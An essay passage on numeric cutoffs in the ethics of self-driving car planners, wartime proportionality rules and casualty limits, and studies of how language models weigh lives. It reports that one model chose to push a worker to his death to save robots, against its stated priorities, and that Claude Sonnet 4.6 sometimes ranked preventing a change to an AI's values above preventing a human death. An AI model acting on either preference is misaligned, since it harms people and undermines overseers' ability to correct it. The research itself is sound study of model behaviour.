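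Path C shows a problem with equal weights. It is worse than A for the passenger and no better for the cyclist, but it gets a lower, and therefore better, score of 3.0 because the two risks are more alike. The planner would choose C over A unless comfort or travel time counted against it. This happens whenever the weight for equality is more than half the weight for the average, so anyone who thinks we should never make one person worse off for the sake of equality without helping anyone else has a reason to keep the equality weight below that level.

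Geisslinger and colleagues intend the responsibility term to reduce how much a responsible person's risk counts, without ever giving the car a reason to endanger that person. But their printed formula divides the sum of everyone's risks by the number of road users and doesn't divide the responsibility term. With ten road users, one person's risk adds a tenth of its value to the total that the car minimizes. If that person is 20% responsible, the formula subtracts a fifth of that value, so the total falls as the danger to them rises. This is probably an oversight, and dividing the responsibility term by ten as well would fix it. Estimating responsibility is harder, since a careless pedestrian and one running from an attacker may look the same to a car.

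### Where the cutoffs return

The planner uses smooth formulas, but it also has a limit called the maximum acceptable risk. It can choose a path above this limit only if no better kind of path is available. The limit can stop a car from overtaking a cyclist when it could wait behind.

Suppose the limit is 1% for each person separately. A path that gives three people a risk of 0.99% each is acceptable, but one that gives one of them 1.01% and the other two nothing is not, even though its total risk is only about a third as large. When no acceptable path is left, the planner also ignores comfort and travel time and compares paths by risk alone, so a tiny increase in danger can change which considerations count. Geisslinger and colleagues compare the limit to a speed limit, which also implies a view about how much danger is worth accepting for mobility.

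The planner's measure of harm has another cutoff, because it uses only the probability of an injury at or above level 3 on a medical scale of severity. A broken wrist below that level adds nothing, while a serious injury and a death count the same. Geisslinger and colleagues did this partly to avoid judging whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, but treating the two as equal is itself a judgement. The German commission instead suggested that programming could put preventing deaths before preventing injuries.

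Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They left out the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users didn't react to the car, and gave the other principles equal weight. They compared their planner with a "selfish" one, which reduced only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks, their planner considerably reduced the danger to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, while the risk to the car's occupants was similar to that under the selfish planner. But in the simulated accidents, harm to other road users was about the same as under the selfish planner, which they attribute to errors in the risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

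These results show that changing the cost function can move risk away from vulnerable people, but they don't show which weights are right. Geisslinger and colleagues give no value for the maximum acceptable risk and leave the weights to a future social consensus. They suggest that countries or even individual users might choose different weights, which would be a problem if passengers could put more risk on cyclists, who have no say. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of different road users. It acknowledges that driving ethics is hard to define objectively and therefore hard to measure.

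### "Excessive" harm in war

The main rule about civilian deaths in war has no formula. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacking civilians deliberately. It also forbids attacks on military targets if the incidental harm to civilians is expected to be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States and Israel are not parties to the treaty, but both accept that a rule of proportionality binds them.

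"Excessive" is a vague word with clear cases on both sides. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the treaty says that the presence of one soldier on leave can't justify destroying a village, but that an attack on a bridge vital for control of a strategic area is acceptable even if it hits some houses. In doubtful cases, the commentary recommends putting the interests of civilians first, much as Williams recommends choosing a clearly permissible act over a borderline one. It also says that incidental losses must never be extensive, whatever the advantage, but many military lawyers reject this absolute limit.

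A computer can estimate how many civilians a bomb would kill, but it can't apply the rule without a way to weigh those deaths against the military gain, and as with Ellis's series of murders, there is no common unit. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia observed that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh the deaths and the gain differently. The military value of a target also changes with the plan. Destroying a radar station may achieve a great deal on the night before an air raid and very little a week later.

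Leaving out the number also keeps both sides from exploiting it. If an army could lawfully kill up to 30 civilians in any attack on a command post, its enemy could protect the post by keeping 31 civilians there, and the army might not try to spare the first 30. But violations of a vague rule are harder to prove.

### Numbers that decide who must approve

The US military has nevertheless used an exact number in its own procedures, called the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". If a strike is expected to kill more civilians than this number, it needs approval from someone more senior. In July 2003, the *New York Times* reported that commanders in the Iraq war needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They had proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he had approved them all. In 2016, *USA Today* reported that the value in the campaign against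 Islamic State was as high as ten in some areas.

If the number works as intended, it determines who decides on a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. With a value of 30, the local commander decides on a strike expected to kill 29 civilians to destroy one parked truck, and should reject it as excessive. A strike expected to kill 31 civilians to stop an imminent attack on a city goes to a senior official, who may lawfully approve it.

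| Expected civilian deaths | Military advantage | Who decides | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | One parked truck | Local commander | No |
| 31 | Stopping an attack on a city | Senior official | Possibly |

A cutoff of this kind needs less justification than a threshold for killing. People can accept it because senior officials have limited time and should spend it on the gravest cases, without believing that the thirty-first death matters more than the thirtieth. It can also encourage planners to use a smaller bomb or wait until a street is empty, to avoid a slow request for approval. But it also gives planners a reason to produce an estimate of 29, and civilian casualty estimates are uncertain enough to make that possible.

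The danger is that people start treating the limit as permission. If a strike has an expected toll of 20 and the limit is 30, an officer may feel that the question of proportionality has already been answered. All 50 strikes sent up for review in Iraq were approved, but this doesn't prove that officers there treated the limit as permission, since they may have sent up only strong cases.

### Numbers reported in Gaza

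In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* and the website Local Call published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, an AI system that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. According to the officers, in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior member. For some senior commanders, it allowed more than 100. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target.

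The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its officers assess the expected advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually.

In December 2024, the *New York Times* reported on orders from the start of the war. One let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. Another limited the total to 500 endangered civilians a day, but commanders soon removed that limit. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but maintained that they were lawful.

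On these accounts, commanders set the limits and software helped to supply the targets. If an officer who expected 19 deaths still had to weigh them against the advantage of that particular strike, the limit of 20 only marked where his authority ended, as the military's statement implies. If a toll below 20 was enough for him to go ahead, the limit had replaced the legal test. The officers' accounts in *+972* suggest the second, but the orders aren't public, so outsiders can't easily tell which is right.

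The faster targeting gets, the less a limit per strike restricts total deaths. With a limit of 15, a hundred strikes could kill up to 1,500 civilians without anyone having to approve more than 15 deaths in a single strike. The risks that fell below an absolutist's cutoff added up in the same way. A daily limit addresses this, but a limit of 500 still allows 25 strikes that each endanger 20 people, and the count resets each day.

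### Who answers for the gap

The two fields leave different things vague. German law specifies what a car may not consider but has no explicit rule about the number of lives at stake, the one factor a car could count fairly easily. The law of war treats that number as relevant but doesn't say what number is acceptable.

| Rule | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| German law on autonomous cars | Life comes before property, and personal features don't count | Whether the number of victims counts |
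| Geisslinger and colleagues' planner | How to calculate and combine risks | The weights and the maximum acceptable risk |
| Additional Protocol I | No deliberate attacks on civilians, and no excessive incidental harm | How much harm is excessive |
| US casualty cut-off value | Who must approve a strike | Whether the strike is lawful |

When a self-driving car injures someone in Germany, the victim doesn't have to show that its programming was wrong. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the registered keeper is liable even without fault, and the victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The technical supervisor is liable only for a negligent or intentional breach of duty. Manufacturers may be liable for a defective product, but the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving compared them to airbag makers, who don't have to pay for a death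 if they did everything reasonable to prevent it. This protects victims well, but a court can award compensation without deciding whether the weights programmed into the car were acceptable.

Civilians harmed in war have no comparable insurance. A state is responsible for an attack that causes excessive harm. A commander can also be prosecuted, but the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes the attack a crime only if the attacker knew the harm would be "clearly excessive". An attack can therefore break the law of war without being a crime, and the word "clearly" leaves borderline cases to the judgement of the people who order the strikes.

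## Where do language models place the line?

An officer can look up a casualty limit, and an engineer can read the weights in a car's planner. Nobody writes such numbers into a language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. But a model still makes a choice when it has to save one of two groups of people, and researchers have tried to infer from many such choices how much weight it gives each life.

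### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave language models pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of lives saved in two countries, and made them answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. From these shares they estimated a utility for every outcome, meaning a score for how strongly the model favours it. For each group of people, they then fitted the curve

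U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives, ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are numbers estimated from the model's choices. Doubling N always adds the same amount, a ln 2. Going from 10 to 20 lives therefore counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, although the second step saves a hundred times as many additional people.

An exchange rate is the number of lives in one group that a model treats as equal to one life in another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, the estimated rate was roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives to one atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such preferences if asked about them directly.

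A single exchange rate can mislead because the rate changes with quantity unless both groups have the same a. Suppose one Japanese life equals ten American lives, and let c be the Japanese value of a divided by the American one. Then N Japanese lives equal 10 × N^c American lives. The values of c in this table are only examples.

| Japanese lives | Equal American lives if c = 0.8 | If c = 1 | If c = 1.2 |
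|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 63 | 100 | 158 |
| 1,000 | 2,512 | 10,000 | 39,811 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |

With c = 0.8, the bias disappears at 100,000 lives and reverses above that, while with c = 1.2 it keeps growing. A report that a model values one nationality ten times as much as another is therefore incomplete unless it states the number of lives at which that ratio holds.

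The curve also has an odd implication for risk. A model that maximised the expected value of U would be indifferent between saving ten people for certain and a coin toss that saves either one or 100, even though the toss saves 50.5 people on average.

This method could not have detected a jump in weight, because a logarithmic curve has no jumps. Mazeika and colleagues also left out groups whose answers fitted the curve badly. Excluding them makes sense for calculating exchange rates, but a jump could cause a bad fit.

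*LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, an October 2025 post by the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium, repeated the experiment on newer models. Most again had unequal rates, though xAI's Grok 4 Fast came close to treating people equally.

The results depend on how the models interpreted the question. The prompt presented the options as "observations about the state of the world" and asked which "implied state" the models preferred. News that ten people in a poor country have survived an illness might imply that its hospitals are improving, and a model could prefer that news without valuing those ten lives more. Mazeika and colleagues found that the estimated utilities stayed similar when they changed the language, the phrasing or the labels of the options. But rephrasing the question doesn't remove this ambiguity if the new version has it too.

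The forced choice is another problem. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reported that GPT-4o valued lives equally once it could give a neutral answer. The formula helps explain how a weak preference can look like a strong one. If two groups have the same a, the exchange rate between them is

e^(difference in b / a).

Suppose the difference in b is 0.23. If a is 1, the rate is about 1.3 to 1, but if a is 0.1, it is about 10 to 1. A large exchange rate can therefore mean that a model strongly favours one group, or that it slightly favours one group and hardly responds to the number of people. The second kind of model might choose a neutral answer if it could. Otherwise it would choose one Japanese person over several Americans, so the rate still matters for a system that has to choose.

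### A news article, a Reddit post and a vlog

People rarely ask a model to choose between lives as a standalone task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models' choices both with no stated task and while they wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models made more than 1.2 million choices across an experiment on countries and another on utilities.

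The experiment on utilities used 50 outcomes, including a nuclear war, gaining or owing money, saving animals and preventing one death in each of seven regions. The models could reason briefly before choosing. Changing the task hardly altered their broad rankings (the average correlation was 0.96), but many individual outcomes moved up or down.

Trhlik and colleagues also calculated an exchange rate for every pair of outcomes by dividing one outcome's utility by the other's. They compared each pair's largest and smallest rates across the five settings. The table gives the shift for the median pair.

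| Model | Largest rate divided by smallest | Outcomes that changed rank between at least two settings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.69 | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.15 | 60% |
| Qwen3 30B | 2.33 | 70% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.49 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.68 | 70% |
| Average | 2.47 | 61% |

Some of these shifts reversed a choice. In six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so in two regions when writing the video script, and in none in the other three settings.

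The 2.47 covers all pairs of outcomes, many of which have nothing to do with human lives, so it does not measure a change in the number of lives that balance one another. For lives compared with large sums of money, the median shift was 1.89. The experiment also always used one prevented death, so it could not show how utility grows with the number of people. If preventing one death has a utility of 2 in one region and 1 in another, this method gives a rate of 2. But on a logarithmic curve with a = 0.5, about seven lives in the second region would equal one in the first.

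Even so, the result is a serious problem for the idea that a model has one threshold. If a threshold for killing shifted by as much as the median exchange rate, a model that switched at 100 lives in one setting could switch at 247 in another, and the average would not be accurate for either. Asking without any task doesn't reveal a more basic threshold either, because the answers in that setting were among the most unusual.

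A designer who uses a model for only one task could sensibly measure its choices in that task, but she would have to repeat the measurement whenever the task changed. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the setting changes the model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user wants to read. In either case, a patient whose treatment depended on the model's answer would have reason to object.

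### Kidneys and coin tosses

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney with choices people had made. The patients differed in features such as age, drinking habits and number of dependent relatives. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the cases leave out most of what real transplant rules consider.

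In clear cases, where one patient was better placed in every respect, more than 90% of people usually agreed, and the models chose the same patient. In cases that divided people, most models often made the minority choice. They gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain, and less to time on the waiting list. A designer who tested a model only on clear cases would miss these differences.

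Some models also gave one feature lexical priority over the others. Two versions of DeepSeek always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People, like DeepSeek, generally put age before drinking, but they would sometimes choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had been seriously ill.

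In another experiment, the models could choose to toss a coin. People used this option in many different cases, while the models rarely did. Replacing it with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made some difference for a few models, but indecision remained rare.

Models were also more uniform when they had to choose a patient. Across 14 cases, about 17% of people's answers went against the majority, while in repeated runs between 0.2% and 6% of a model's answers went against its own usual choice, depending on the model. Part of this difference is expected, because the human figure combines many people who disagree with one another. Williams would allow a program to settle a borderline case arbitrarily and then stick to its choice, so consistency isn't a fault in itself. But a doctor who sees the same recommendation 60 times could easily conclude that a borderline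 case was clear.

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four open models on decisions by 132 people, using 30 cases from each person and testing the models on ten others. The models became better at predicting people's choices. Qwen 3 14B, for example, went from 45% to 66% correct when tossing a coin was an option. None of the four had chosen the toss before training. All of them did afterwards, but more than 60% of their tosses were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed a coin.

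### One life against five

Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave ten small and medium-sized models *CORDA*, a set of 90 moral dilemmas that includes a counterpart to the case of the surgeon who could kill one patient to save five. Four of the dilemmas offer the same trade of one life for five but differ in how the one person dies.

All ten models pulled a switch to redirect a trolley from five people towards one in more than 90% of runs. Nine of the ten did nothing in more than half of the runs when saving the five required pushing someone off a bridge. Most also refused to kill a healthy patient for organs, and continued to refuse when prompted to follow a list of priorities that put minimising harm to humans first.

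These models seem to have a threshold T for killing one person of five or less in the switch case and above five in the transplant case. A model that refuses the transplant could have a threshold of six or a million, or no threshold at all. These cases can't show which, because the numbers in them never change.

Singh and colleagues suspect that the models learned to avoid text that resembles direct harm, and that this training overrides the priorities in the prompt. That may be right, but most people would also refuse the transplant, so a model could have learned the same judgement from human writing. The cases are also famous, and the models' training data may have included them along with the usual answers. The results are harder still to interpret because Singh and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as a decision to do nothing, and one model, GPT-OSS 20B, refused to answer 29% of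 the medical prompts.

The models' failure to follow instructions matters to a designer whichever explanation is correct. Every model made some choices that violated the stated priorities both before and after reading them. These cases made up between 14% and 27% of the combinations that Singh and colleagues tested. In one case, a model instructed to put humans before robots chose to push a maintenance worker off a building to save four robots. Its stated reason was that the robots could help rescue people in the future.

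### Do larger models judge more like people?

The models in *CORDA* were fairly small, and larger ones may behave differently. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 versions of models with the public's votes in the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars. He measured how strongly each model responded to nine factors, such as age and the number of people, and combined the differences from the public's average responses into one distance, D. If S is the size of the model, the overall pattern was

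D ∝ S^(−0.10).

A model ten times as large was about 21% closer to the public's preferences on average, and a model would have to be about 1,000 times as large to halve the distance. Size explained only about half of the variation in distance. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer to the public's preferences, especially the smaller ones.

This measure can't locate a threshold because it averages responses. Two models could both save the larger group in 80% of cases, even if one does so 80% of the time whatever the numbers are and the other always does so once the difference reaches two people.

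A language model's choices aren't necessarily morally better when they are closer to the public's. The public prefers to save the young, which conflicts with the German ban on choosing victims by age.

### One ranking or many?

Exchange rates rely on a model's choices fitting a single ranking, without circles like the rescuer's among a death, injuries and headaches. Mazeika and colleagues found such circles in fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes they sampled for the largest models. However, the outcomes varied widely, including a gift of $10 and a devastating asteroid impact, and outcomes that different are easy to rank consistently.

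*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) used options that are harder to compare. Wasson, Song and colleagues gave five models pairs of short stories in which someone violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which violation was worse. They used six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, which made 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all.

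In 36 of the 60 sets, the violations could be put in a single ranking such that the model had at least a 50% probability of choosing the higher-ranked violation in each pair. That probability was at least 90% for every pair in only eight sets. Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

These choices weren't random. Seven principles form 21 pairs, and if a model decided each pair by a separate coin toss, its choices would fit a ranking only about once in 400 sets. But a ranking that changes when two stories swap places is weak evidence of which values a model gives more weight.

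When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking. For three of those four, that ranking matched none of the model's individual sets.

| Presentation | Chooses A over B | Chooses B over C | Chooses A over C | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 70% | 40% | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| Reversed order | 40% | 40% | 90% | B beats A, A beats C, C beats B |
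| Average | 65% | 55% | 65% | A beats B and C, B beats C |

The choices form a circle in each order of presentation, but averaging the two orders produces a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders. This is reasonable because a model may tend to choose whichever option comes first, and averaging can cancel that bias and may reveal a real preference beneath it. In use, however, a program receives the options in only one order, and the person affected gets the answer for that order.

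Wasson and colleagues tested moral violations rather than numbers of lives, and numbers of lives may be easier to rank. They also read each choice from the model's first word, before any reasoning. Models that reason first might be more consistent, though reasoning did not remove the effects of context in the experiment by Trhlik and colleagues.

### Looking for the switching point

To find a threshold for killing, a researcher would need to vary only the number of people in danger in a given case. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) come closest to this in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* They gave models 640 versions of a dilemma about a self-driving car with failed brakes, with one to five people in each group. They measured how often a model saved the larger group, but they were mainly interested in the reasons it gave.

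Models appealed more to consequences when the groups differed in size, and more to duties and fairness when the groups were equal. They also tended to appeal more to duties when they reasoned before choosing, and more to consequences when they explained a choice afterwards. A model's explanation of why it switched at a certain number would therefore be weak evidence of what made it switch.

None of these experiments varies the number of lives finely enough to locate a switching point. Samway and colleagues stop at five people, while philosophers have suggested thresholds such as 50 and 1,000 for killing or torture. Mazeika and colleagues use different quantities but draw a smooth curve through the results. *CORDA* compares only one life with five in its trolley and transplant cases.

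The missing experiment would be simple in principle. If a model always gave the same answer to the same question and never switched back as the number rose, ten questions could find any threshold from 1 to 1,024, because each question can rule out half of the remaining values. Real models sometimes change their answers, so a researcher would have to repeat each question many times. The researcher would also have to test both orders of the options and several tasks, since either might change the result.

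Finding the switching point would still not show whether any moral weight had jumped there. To test this, the researcher could add cases that require two killings, where the answer depends on whether the constraint works like a heavy weight or like a switch.

### Does a model obey a stated cutoff?

Instead of measuring a model's threshold, a designer might try writing one into the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether open models follow a threshold stated in the prompt, though the task was answering short factual questions, not saving lives.

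Each model was prompted to answer only if its probability of being correct was above a threshold t, and to abstain otherwise. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t. As t rises, a model that follows this rule should abstain more often or equally often. In some runs, Moon also instructed the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of abstentions for 12 versions of four small models.

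| Threshold in the prompt | Without the extra line | With the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

The extra line greatly changed how often the models abstained, while raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect. Without the line, the higher threshold even made the models abstain slightly less. Someone who tested only the prompt with the extra line and a threshold of 0.9 would see the models abstain 92% of the time and might conclude that they were obeying a strict rule.

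A model could abstain this often and still follow the rule if it rated nearly all its answers as probably wrong. Moon therefore also told the models the probability that an answer was correct. If that probability is 0.7, a model should give the answer when the threshold is 0.5 and withhold it when the threshold is 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. A larger model, Qwen3 14B, scored 0.46 on a smaller version of this test, but raising the threshold increased its abstention rate on its own answers by only 3.4 percentage points.

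The most capable models may do better. Moon cites an earlier study in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they would have scored higher by never answering. We also don't know how these results carry over to decisions about lives, where a model has to compare a number of people with T rather than its own chance of being right with t. But a designer can't assume that a model will apply a cutoff just because its prompt includes one.

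Training a model to follow the threshold helped only partly. Moon trained one model on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at other thresholds. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered at least as many. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but more than 90% when Moon added a request to keep replies short.

The more dependable method left the comparison with t to ordinary code. The model estimated the probability that its answer was correct, and Moon adjusted that estimate using questions with known answers before the code applied the threshold. The share of questions answered then fell from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. A hospital could similarly have a model estimate each patient's chance of survival and have separate code apply the 50% cutoff.

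This guarantees that the cutoff is where the designer put it, but it doesn't make the estimates accurate. When Moon adjusted the estimates on one collection of questions and used them on another, the system did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than it would have by never answering. A hospital that adjusted its model on one group of patients and used it on another could make the same kind of mistake, even with its cutoff at exactly 50%.
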